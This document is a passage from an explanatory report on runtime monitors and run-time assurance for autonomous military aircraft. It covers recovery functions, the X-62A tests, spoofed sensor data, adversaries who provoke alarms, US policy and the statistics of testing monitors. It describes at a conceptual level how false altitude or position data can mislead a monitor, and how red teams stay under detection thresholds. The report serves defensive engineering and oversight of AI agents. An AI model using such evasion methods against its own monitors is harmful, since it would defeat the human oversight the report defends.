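| PX4 | Isolation | 121.1 MB | 6.69 ms |
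| PX4 | Isolation and DATUM | 135.1 MB | 6.94 ms |

DATUM itself added about 14 megabytes and a quarter of a millisecond of delay with either autopilot. The delay is small compared with the 2 to 5 milliseconds that a message typically takes between ground station and drone, according to an earlier test of the monitor, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues' *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025).

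Isolation added more delay, especially with PX4, where the increase was 5.7 milliseconds. For ArduPilot, the increase was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Amorim and colleagues attribute most of the delay to busy-waiting, in which a program repeatedly checks the shared memory for new messages. They expect a more careful design to reduce the delay. Busy-waiting also uses processor time, but they did not report how much.

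The simulated drone remained easy to control from the ground despite the delay. A real one may behave differently, though the researchers expect similar results because the two share much of their code. The rules can also forbid useful actions. The researchers note that a skilled operator might open the parachute early to avoid a head-on collision.

### Proving that code is sound

A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs instead of only limiting their damage, as isolation does. Proofs have taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents evidence that the work required is falling. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude models to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs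 that had gone unnoticed for years.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. A proof covers every input up to a stated limit, not only those tried in a test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs end normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes. The overlong message that overwrites a program's memory exploits this kind of memory error.

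The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per test program. Nobody has to read them, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense before it produces a valid one (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

On an aircraft, the best candidates for such proofs are the monitor, the recovery function and the parsers, which convert incoming messages into data that a program can use. All three can be fairly small, and DARPA blames faulty parsers for a significant share of successful attacks.

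The proofs apply to compiled code on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An aircraft with a different processor would need new proofs. Neither the old proofs nor the new ones would cover a chip that somebody altered during manufacture, or a bit that radiation flips in flight, because the real hardware would not match the model.

A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. The YFQ-42A's autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight, and a proof about memory would not rule out that error. Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing the right specification. Nobody has a complete specification of what an aircraft or a runway looks like, so a proof about the library that runs a neural network does not show that the network recognises either.

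### What official reports show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that the Department of Defense had been late to prioritise the security of its weapons. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) quotes the report's finding that warnings were so common that operators had become desensitised to them, which matters for any runtime monitor. One programme needed months to install security patches that were due within three weeks, because each required so much testing. A message rule that blocks a dangerous command could protect an aircraft until the patch is installed, provided that the rule takes less time to test.

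According to GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer major programmes completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than in the year before. Among programmes on a faster route meant to take five years, 4 of 19 had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving to the next stage, compared with 3 of 12 a year earlier. The programme to replace the radar on the B-52 bomber, which the Air Force expects to fly through the 2050s, plans two key cybersecurity tests after production begins, when weaknesses are harder to fix.

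These figures show whether programmes carry out tests, but not what the tests find or how well an aircraft would detect an intruder. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports on individual weapons each year, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), but outsiders may find such reports harder to obtain. POGO, which monitors the US government, reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had removed the links to them, citing operational security. The files were still on the website on 17 August, and POGO has published copies. Staff cuts have also limited the office's oversight of the 173 programmes on its list, according to a GAO finding of June 2026 described by Legis1.

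The Air Force did not let GAO publish even the cost of the software for new sensors on the F-22 fighter, or how much of it was finished. There is even less public evidence on data-bus monitors in service. The AnoMili results come from test buses, and an air force has good reason to conceal which aircraft carry such a monitor and what triggers it, since an adversary could use that information to avoid detection.

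## What the aircraft does after an alarm

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over when a monitor raises an alarm. Run-time assurance lets the aircraft respond by itself. A simple, trusted monitor supervises a complex function that engineers cannot certify by the usual methods, and a simple, trusted controller replaces that function when it endangers the aircraft. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to a 1998 paper on control systems and to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who in 2001 described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

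### The five parts

The standards organisation ASTM publishes the main standard for this design, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It names five parts, and the table shows these parts in a system that stops an aircraft from flying into the ground.

| Part | Task | In ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal conditions | The autonomy agent or a pilot |
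| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use it | Checks position, altitude and speed |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits and selects who controls it | Compares the aircraft's escape path with the terrain |
| Switch | Connects exactly one controller at a time | Disconnects the agent |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | Rolls the aircraft upright and climbs |

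The complex function can be a person. In the standard's example of ground-collision avoidance, it is the pilot, who is licensed but may still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

The designer sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safety, and if the aircraft crosses it, the system has failed. The inner one triggers the recovery function early enough to prevent that. The designer also has to work out where the protection applies:

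D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Here each R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, each M is the set in which one monitor works, and D is the set in which at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work. If the monitor recognises a dangerous dive at any speed but the recovery function needs at least 120 metres per second to pull out, the agent must not dive at lower speeds. Losing a sensor can shrink D during a flight, so an aircraft that can no longer measure its height above the ground should climb above the highest terrain nearby.

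### One ground-collision warning

Automatic ground-collision avoidance has the best record of any run-time assurance system. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, credits it with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023. Those aircraft had pilots, but the same sequence works with an autonomy agent. Suppose the agent follows a target into a steeply banked 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second:

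1. The input manager checks the altitude, position and speed, and passes them on with figures for their accuracy and age.
2. The safety monitor repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. When that path comes within 50 metres of the terrain on a stored map, the monitor selects the recovery function.
3. The switch disconnects the agent. The recovery function has been running all along, because the standard requires its output to be ready at the moment of selection.
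4. The recovery function rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the flight path is clear of the terrain, the monitor gives control back to the agent.

The aircraft loses 125 metres of height for every second it spends in the dive. The pull-up itself costs

(v² ÷ a) × (1 − cos γ)

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle and a the acceleration that bends the path upwards. At 5 g, about 4 g remains for this after gravity, so the loss is (250² ÷ 39.2) × 0.134, or 213 metres. The other times in the table are illustrative.

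| Step | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the inputs | 0.08 s | 10 m |
| Detecting the danger and confirming it | 0.16 s | 20 m |
| Selecting the recovery function and switching | 0.08 s | 10 m |
| Rolling the wings level | 0.80 s | 100 m |
| Building up to 5 g | 0.40 s | 50 m |
| Pulling out of the dive | 3.3 s | 213 m |
| Total | 4.8 s | 403 m |

The monitor must therefore act at least 403 metres above the ground, or 453 metres with the 50-metre margin. ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay, from the sensor's reading to the end of the recovery. In this example, electronic delays make up only 40 metres of the total, so a faster roll would help more than faster computers.

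### When the altitude is false

The calculation depends on an accurate altitude reading. If the reading is 150 metres too high, the monitor acts when the aircraft is really at 303 metres, and the aircraft hits the ground before it can level out, even though the monitor followed its rule exactly. If the reading is 150 metres too low, the recovery function may order an unnecessary climb. Over a battlefield, this could expose a low-flying jet to enemy radar.

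A false position can have the same effect, because the monitor looks up the wrong part of the terrain map. On a 30-degree slope, a sideways error of 150 metres changes the expected ground height by 87 metres, which is more than the margin.

Increasing the margin is a poor way to compensate for a false altitude reading. Tolerating an error of 150 metres would require a margin of 150 metres, and a jet in level flight at 100 metres would then trigger the recovery function continuously. A radar altimeter helps more because it measures height above the ground directly, without the satellites or the map.

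### Assured and unassured data

ASTM separates data into assured and unassured. The safety monitor and the recovery function may use only assured data. Unassured data must pass through the input manager, which removes impossible values and then checks whether the rest is consistent. The input manager can also combine data from several weak sensors into one better source.

These checks must run before the safety monitor because the monitor and the recovery function use the same data. If both received a false altitude, the monitor would switch to the recovery function at the wrong moment, and the recovery function would then use that altitude to fly the aircraft. A later check might find the error only after the aircraft had begun the wrong manoeuvre.

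The agent's commands are also unassured. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, these commands went straight to the safety monitor, and the drafting group was debating whether to route them through the input manager. The published edition routes them through the input manager whenever the monitor examines the agent's commands directly. This also protects the monitor from an agent whose software has been altered, because a malformed message could otherwise crash the monitor or exploit a bug in it.

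A component is "assured" if there is enough evidence that engineers developed it with the necessary rigour, but its readings can still be false. For example, a certified satellite receiver can report a spoofed position. The standard partly addresses this by requiring consistency checks on all data, assured or not. But most of its examples are accidental errors, such as a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees or a message with a wrong parity bit, and a good spoofer would cause none of them. A military designer therefore has to add checks against the physics of flight and independent position fixes.

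Some of those checks are slow. The altitude rule from the chapter on health monitoring, for example, waits until two sources have disagreed for two seconds. If the safety monitor started that check only when the ground came close, the jet in the example would lose another 250 metres. The input manager therefore has to run such checks throughout the flight, so that the result for each sensor is ready when the monitor needs it. Near the ground, the monitor can use the lower of two conflicting altitudes until the check finishes, because a needless climb is usually less harmful than a crash.

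### The X-62A

A trusted monitor allows the US Air Force to test AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that this system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers left the system unchanged when they installed machine-learning agents in 2022.

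The agents could therefore change quickly. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. The team could hardly have certified each version by the usual methods at that pace. The monitor tracks what the aircraft does, so it needs no information about how the agent works. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test had counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

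The tests included mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch in these fights. That is good evidence about the agents, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips intervened, which would be better evidence about the monitor.

The X-62A's recovery ends with a human pilot at the controls, whereas an uncrewed fighter needs software that can fly it until it lands. The X-62A's limits were also deliberately tight. Castrejon describes how engineers shrink the range of permitted speeds and manoeuvres to a "sandbox" well inside what the aircraft can do, but a fighter in combat may need to fly outside that range to evade a missile.

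### Several monitors and one switch

An aircraft has to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace at once, and each danger may need its own monitor. These monitors can select conflicting responses. If the terrain monitor selects a climb while the traffic monitor selects a descent, the switch can act on only one of them. ASTM therefore requires an arbitrator, a part of the safety monitor that picks one response by a fixed order of priority, such as lowest risk first. Nagarajan and colleagues write that choosing between conflicting responses needs more research.

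The American company Shield AI is developing such a design for Hivemind, its software for flying military missions. It sits between Hivemind and the flight controls. The company's own account, by Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, lists three tests:

- **June 2025:** A ground-collision monitor on a Cessna 170 gave correct "Pull Up" warnings for simulated terrain.
- **August 2025:** On a remote-controlled aircraft, Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened.
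- **November 2025:** A Bearhawk 5 light aircraft carried monitors for both terrain and traffic. With traffic on its right and terrain also in the way, it turned left and climbed.

The November flight is the most informative, because one manoeuvre had to satisfy two monitors. Logan gives no rates for false alarms or missed dangers. The traffic monitor also relied on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. An enemy aircraft would not broadcast its position, or might broadcast a false one. In December 2025 the company was working on avoiding aircraft that do not cooperate, and planned to offer the design to customers by mid-2026.

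Another approach adjusts the agent's commands instead of replacing the agent. Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory explained to Castrejon that such a filter looks for the safe command closest to the agent's original command. For example, a filter might limit an aircraft's speed toward a border to one-tenth of the remaining distance per second. At 400 metres, it would reduce a command for 60 metres per second to 40 and leave a command for 30 unchanged. The agent keeps control of everything else, and several limits can apply together. But this filter also depends on accurate data. If the position data place the aircraft 150 metres farther from the border than it is, the filter will still allow 15 metres per second at the border, so the aircraft can cross it.

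### Responses short of taking control

Handing control to the recovery function is a drastic response that many alarms do not require. For instance, a broken satellite receiver does not make the agent less capable. The aircraft can choose from a range of responses and use several at once.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust one sensor | The monitor knows which sensor is wrong, and independent ones remain | The remaining sensors share the same cause |
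| Substitute a prediction | The gap is short and the aircraft's motion is easy to predict | The error grows until a true reading arrives |
| Restrict the mission | The state is uncertain, but within known limits | The aircraft may no longer be able to do its task |
| Withhold weapons | The target, the position or the software is in doubt | The aircraft cannot defend itself or others |
| Hand control to the recovery function | The agent has failed a software check or is about to break a safety limit | The recovery function may use the same false data |
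| Return or land | The aircraft cannot continue safely, or cannot do anything useful | The route home needs a true position |

The aircraft can choose its response according to how uncertain its estimates are. In the inertial-navigation example from the chapter on satellite signals, the position error the aircraft must allow for (three standard deviations) reaches 150 metres about 80 seconds after a position fix and about 900 metres after ten minutes. Suppose the aircraft stops using its satellite receiver at the moment of the fix, and that 150 metres is the largest error at which it may use weapons. After about 80 seconds it withholds them but continues its patrol, keeping further from the border as the possible error grows. If the patrol area allows an error of at most 900 metres, the aircraft turns back after about ten minutes unless it has obtained a new fix.

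If an aircraft turns back because of false satellite signals but still navigates by them, the spoofer can steer it away from home. The aircraft needs a route it can fly using only the sensors still judged reliable, such as a fixed heading at a safe height until it reaches an area where it can fix its position from terrain or stars.

### Flying without the rejected sensor

After rejecting a sensor, the aircraft needs a substitute for its readings. MARS and VIMU, the drone systems that detect false motion readings, switch to an estimate that those readings did not influence. A more general method must first identify the affected sensors. DeLorean, which Dash, Li and colleagues first described in 2022 in work on diagnosis-guided recovery, traces the errors that an attack causes back to particular sensors. It then uses stored records of the vehicle's earlier motion to reconstruct only the quantities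 those sensors measured, and keeps the healthy sensors in use. It recovered from more than 90 per cent of attacks in tests on four real and two simulated robotic vehicles.

The aircraft has to identify the corrupted sensor correctly, because the reconstruction drifts faster with every healthy sensor it discards. The result applies only partly to a jet. Small ground robots and drones can slow down or stop while they recover, but a jet covers 15 kilometres in a minute and has to keep manoeuvring using the reconstructed values.

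A designer can also choose the recovery manoeuvre by its chance of success. The computer predicts the aircraft's future state as a spread of possibilities, then looks for the commands most likely to bring it into a safe region by a deadline:

maximise P( x(N) ∈ S )

where x(N) is the state after N steps and S is the safe region. Suppose S is a band of altitudes 200 metres deep, and every manoeuvre aims for its middle. A climb of 10 seconds ends with an uncertainty of 40 metres (one standard deviation), and a gentler one of 30 seconds with 80 metres, because errors have had longer to build up. If they follow a bell curve, the short climb ends inside the band with a probability of 98.8 per cent and the long one with 79 per cent. The calculation assumes that the designer knows the size of the errors when the manoeuvre begins. If an attack went unnoticed for a minute before the alarm, the starting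 estimate may be further off than the computer assumes, and both probabilities are too high.

### Alarms that an adversary provokes

An adversary who knows how the aircraft responds to alarms can set them off on purpose. If the aircraft flies home whenever it loses satellite navigation, a cheap jammer can keep it out of an area as well as a missile can. The alarm is correct in this case, so the adversary does not need to deceive the monitor. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate, but a rate measured in ordinary flight does not predict how often an adversary can trigger the monitor.

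There is a strong case for continuing under suspicion. The decision should depend on the danger of flying on, which is different from the probability of an attack. If p is the chance of losing the aircraft by continuing, L the cost of losing it and C the cost of giving up the mission, turning back is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If losing the aircraft is 20 times as bad as giving up the mission, the aircraft should turn back when the chance of loss exceeds 5 per cent. Jamming might lead to the loss of an aircraft that navigates well without satellites in only 2 per cent of cases, so that aircraft should continue even when it is certain it is being jammed. Turning back predictably also makes giving up the mission worse, because an adversary who has succeeded once can use the same jammer against every later flight.

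The case against continuing is that the aircraft may underestimate p. An adversary may jam one sensor openly so that the aircraft switches to another that the adversary already controls, and the software that estimates p may itself be compromised. The formula also leaves out harm to other people. An armed aircraft with a wrong position could attack civilians or its own side, and no number of saved missions justifies that risk. It therefore makes sense to decide about flight and weapons separately. After an alarm, the aircraft can often keep flying, but it should withhold its weapons as soon as it cannot confirm its position and target by means that the adversary is unlikely to control.

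An adversary might also try to make control jump back and forth between the agent and the recovery function. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it. Designers can set a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it. If the recovery function takes over at 453 metres, the agent might regain control only above 600 metres, and only after several seconds without an alarm. Designers can also lock the agent out for the rest of the flight after, say, three handovers in ten minutes, but an adversary could then trigger the lockout by provoking three alarms in that time.

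An adversary can provoke an alarm or cause an accident for political reasons. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons. His office said the concern was that the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights in allied countries because of such incidents.

### What the supervisor needs to know

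A human supervisor on the ground can help only if given information they can use to make a decision. A bare warning such as "navigation anomaly" is of little use, particularly to operators who have seen many of them. A better message might read: "Satellite position rejected at 14:02. Flying on inertial navigation, position within 300 metres. Weapons withheld. Turning back at 14:12 unless a terrain fix succeeds." From this, the supervisor can see what data the aircraft has rejected, what it is doing instead and how much time is left to object. If the message includes a probability of attack, it should also give the starting probability used to calculate it.

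The supervisor may have information that the aircraft lacks, such as that a friendly unit is testing a jammer nearby. But an adversary who controls the ground station could use the supervisor's link to tell the aircraft to ignore an alarm. The designer can therefore let any authorised operator add restrictions immediately, but require a second person's signature to remove them. If the link fails, the restrictions stay in place.

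### What US policy requires

The main American rules are in Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which does not apply to unarmed aircraft. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has never had a clear definition, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Other provisions bear more directly on what happens after an alarm:

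- The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input.
- The operator must receive clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The design must include protection against tampering, and any AI in it must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

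The directive's rule on area is the most important one for an aircraft that can no longer determine its position reliably. If the aircraft cannot establish that an attack would stay inside the permitted area, the rule supports withholding weapons. If jamming has also cut the link, the aircraft cannot ask the operator and can only end the attack. The directive sets no detection rates, false-alarm rates or response times.

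Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver under the directive within 30 days and to include its reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

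In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary.

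In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with more specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, adequate monitoring data for its controllers, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Manual control is of little use when an uncrewed aircraft's link is jammed, so the recovery function would have to keep the aircraft safe until contact returned. The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If this record included every unexplained handover to a recovery function, investigators could look for places where aircraft turn back unusually often, which might reveal an adversary triggering the alarms.

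## Testing whether the monitors work

A recovery function can save an aircraft only if the monitor triggers it in time, but triggering it needlessly can ruin a mission or endanger the aircraft. Before relying on a monitor, an operator therefore needs to know how often it detects faults and attacks, and how often it raises false alarms. Good estimates of these rates require thousands of flight hours and hundreds of attacks, so testers mostly use recordings and simulators, and reserve real flights for tests that require them.

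### From recorded flights to a red team

| Stage | What testers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the monitor on recordings of normal flights | False-alarm rate, computing load | Whether the monitor detects attacks |
| Injected faults | Add errors to recordings or simulated flights | Detection rate and time to detection in thousands of cases | Faults that nobody thought of |
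| Hardware in the loop | Connect the real flight computers and data bus to a simulator | Delays, overloads and crashes in the real equipment | Radio reception, vibration, true aerodynamics |
| Live interference | Jam or spoof a flying aircraft on a test range | How real antennas and sensors react together | Reliable rates, because there are few trials |
| Red team | Attack the aircraft with full knowledge of the monitor | Weaknesses that exist | That no weaknesses remain |

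A computer that runs the monitor 50 times faster than real time can replay 3,000 hours of recordings in two and a half days. The recordings must be new to the monitor's designers, because thresholds tuned on certain flights work better on those flights than on others. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, applies this principle to AI models by having testers keep an independent set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data.

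The recorded flights must also have been normal. If an intruder had already altered the aircraft when the flights were recorded, the designers would set the monitor's thresholds to accept the effects of the tampering. The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) lets testers search a system for malicious code and signs of earlier intrusions before they begin testing.

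Testers can measure detection by adding errors to the recordings, but this works only for the first moments of an attack. If they add 50 metres to the altitude readings from a level flight, a real autopilot would descend in response, changing the pitch, speed and air pressure, but the recorded aircraft stays level. A simulator lets the aircraft react, though only as its model predicts. The drone monitor VIMU, for example, kept its drone flying much longer in simulation than in reality.

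The monitor can fail too, so it needs the same testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing how software handles invalid inputs, slow networks, full memory and several programs using the same data at once. If a monitor crashes under these conditions, other equipment should at least be able to detect the crash, for example because the monitor's heartbeat signal stops.

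Hardware-in-the-loop testing exposes delays that a simulation leaves out, such as the time a warning is queued for the data bus. It also lets testers try attacks that would be too dangerous in the air. Some of these attacks damage the equipment, so the Department of War tells programmes to budget for test articles that they can restore or throw away.

Only a live test shows how an antenna on a real airframe receives a false signal. These tests are scarce because the signals can reach airliners outside the test range. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests testing in steps, starting with a simulation, then a small drone, then a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally the intended aircraft. The substitutes are cheaper and safer, but their noise and handling differ from the final aircraft's, so testers have to measure the false-alarm rate again on that aircraft. The think tank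 CNAS (2025) argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test-safety policies to autonomous systems because their failures pose a different risk to human life than failures of crewed aircraft.

Run-time assurance can protect an aircraft during these flights, but when the safety monitor itself is being tested, the aircraft needs a second safeguard. In one case described in the Department of Defense's guidebook, a drone flown by a neural network had already been through the required airworthiness and safety processes when experts analysed how it was controlled. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection against leaving the flight envelope and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for handing control to a human.

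A red team that knows the design can keep its attacks just below the monitor's thresholds, combine several weaknesses or set off alarms on purpose. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this team found no way through in the time it had. DARPA, for example, gave the attackers of its protected helicopter six weeks. The team's assumptions about the adversary may also be wrong.

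### How many hours and how many attacks

If a monitor raises false alarms at random at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of none in n hours is

P = e^(−rn)

This probability falls to 5 per cent when rn = ln 20, or about 3. A test of n hours without a false alarm therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a false-alarm rate no higher than about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

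To show a detection rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a monitor must catch at least 59 attacks without a miss. If it caught exactly 95 per cent of attacks, the probability of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. For 58 attacks, the probability would be 5.1 per cent, which is just too high. Showing a detection rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 attacks without a miss. The table shows how much longer a test has to be if the monitor makes mistakes.

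| Mistakes during the test | Hours to show fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours | Attacks to show at least 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 59 |
| 1 | 4,744 | 93 |
| 2 | 6,296 | 124 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan a 2,996-hour test and extend it to 4,744 hours only because a false alarm occurs, a monitor that averages exactly one false alarm per 1,000 hours has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

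A monitor that is better than required can still fail the test. If its true rate is one false alarm in 3,000 hours, a third of the rate allowed, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a 3,000-hour test without one. At one in 10,000 hours, the chance is 74 per cent. A developer who expects to pass at the first attempt therefore needs either a monitor far better than the requirement or a longer test that allows some false alarms.

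Four prototypes that each fly ten hours a week would take 75 weeks to collect 3,000 hours. A hundred aircraft in service, flying 300 hours a year each, would take about five weeks. An air force can test the monitor on such a fleet without letting it act, by recording what it would have done. Replaying 300 hours of recorded flight ten times does not count as 3,000 hours, because the repeats contain no new weather, faults or manoeuvres.

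The figure of 59 applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Testing three kinds of attack at four speeds each gives 12 combinations, so supporting the same claim for every combination would take 12 × 59 = 708 trials. The trials must also be independent, and 59 trials using one transmitter on one afternoon are close to a single trial repeated 59 times.

An average detection rate is an even worse guide to how a monitor will perform against an adversary who can choose the attack. Suppose a monitor always catches 95 of 100 possible attacks and always misses the other five. Testers who pick attacks at random will measure a detection rate of about 95 per cent, but an adversary who knows the monitor's design will use one of the five it misses and succeed every time.

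### Reading a published claim

Six questions help a reader judge a published result:

1. What is the unit of the false-alarm rate: per reading, per run or per flight hour?
2. Did the attacks take place in a simulator, in the software of a real aircraft, or as physical interference?
3. What kind of aircraft was it?
4. Could the attacker adapt to the monitor?
5. Did the aircraft hover, cruise or make the hard turns of combat?
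6. How many independent trials support the figure?

The table applies these questions to three drone monitors from 2025, all of which check motion sensors. The last row gives the strongest claim that the trials can support with 95 per cent confidence.

| Question | MARS | VIMU | *Stability-Drift Early Warning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of the false-alarm rate | Per reading | One real mission | Per run |
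| Setting | Simulation, and real flights with false readings added in software | Simulation and real flights | Simulation |
| Aircraft | Quadcopter | Quadcopter | Quadcopter |
| Attacker | Set patterns, some weak or slowly growing | Errors of set sizes | Set patterns that grow slowly |
| Flying | Hovering, waypoints, a square | A fixed mission | Hovering, slow flight, waypoints |
| What the trials support | At least 74% detection of each type in real flight, if it caught all ten | At least 94% detection of large errors, from 50 simulated flights per case | False alarms in at most 14% of runs, from 20 clean ones |

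None of these results shows how the monitor would perform on a jet or against an attacker who changes tactics in response to it. VIMU's single clean mission provides almost no evidence about its false alarm rate, because a monitor that raised false alarms on nine missions out of ten would still pass one such test in ten.

The swarm experiments that Park and Yoo published in August 2026 have the same weakness. Their check on inertial sensors caught all 20 simulated attacks at each speed, which supports a detection rate of at least 86 per cent. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal flights, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

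CNAS notes that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate with its operational performance. A monitor that eventually detects 99 per cent of false gyroscope readings is useless if its alarms come too late to prevent a crash.

### After a change to the aircraft, its software or its agent

A monitor's thresholds fit one aircraft with one set of software. For example, the CUSUM in the chapter on motion sensors checks for position errors in one direction and raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours. If an update shifts its residuals by 0.6 metres in that direction, a fifth of their normal scatter, false alarms come about every five hours. A shift of the same size in the other direction is harder to notice because it makes alarms rarer, but a lasting 3-metre error then takes almost 10 seconds to detect instead of 6.

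A retrained agent can shift the residuals even if nothing else on the aircraft changes. If the new agent turns harder than the old one, the aircraft spends more time in conditions where the flight model is least accurate.

| Change | What may shift | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New flight software | Timing, order of steps, bus messages | Hardware in the loop, injected faults, red team |
| Retrained agent | Manoeuvres, and therefore residuals | New normal flights, injected faults |
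| Smaller version of a neural network for a different chip | Confidence scores, running time | Independent test images, hardware in the loop |
| New sensor or antenna | Noise, delays, voltage on the bus | New normal flights, live interference |
| New weapon or fuel tank | Weight, balance, drag | Normal flights with and without the load, injected faults in hard turns |
| New monitor thresholds | False-alarm and detection rates | Replay, injected faults, red team |

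Testers can replay old recordings through a new version of the monitor, but the recordings may no longer represent normal flight after a change to the aircraft or its agent. Testers could not collect 3,000 new hours after every such change at the pace of the X-62A tests, where engineers changed flight-critical software throughout a series of 21 flights.

Testers can start by comparing the average of old and new residuals. If residuals are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 metres, the average of 225 of them has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. At five readings a second, a shift of 0.6 metres therefore stands out after 45 seconds. The comparison takes longer with real residuals because they depend on each other, and testers have to repeat it for each kind of manoeuvre. It can detect a shift in the average but not a change in the rare, large residuals that cause most false alarms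 in a chi-square test.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends automating failure tests and repeating them after code changes. An unchanged aircraft may also need new tests. The Department of War requires programmes to reassess cyber risks when somebody discovers a new vulnerability or method of attack, or when the supply chain or the way the system is operated changes.

### What official guidance requires

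The Department of War's manual requires tests to provide data on whether a system can detect anomalies caused by cyber events, determine their cause, report them and recover, which are also the tasks of a runtime monitor. An aircraft that detected an anomaly caused by an attack but attributed it to a broken sensor would have failed to determine the cause. Test teams must be independent of the developers, and the tests have to include intermittent and broken communication links, which would force an aircraft to respond without its operator.

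The manual tells testers to measure performance against the requirements a programme has specified. An air force that wants no more than one false alarm in 1,000 hours therefore has to include that figure in its requirements, along with the conditions in which it applies.

For AI, the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing calls for timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a model receives. It also calls for a plan to identify changes that may require new tests, and for support for automatic alerts and rollback to earlier versions. But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods mature. Developers often train air-combat agents this way, so the manual does not yet cover some of the software that most needs a monitor.

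DOT&E, the office that issued the manual, announced in March 2026 that it would work with its partners to overhaul its test policy and manuals. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests done during development. In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive on putting its ethical principles for AI into practice.

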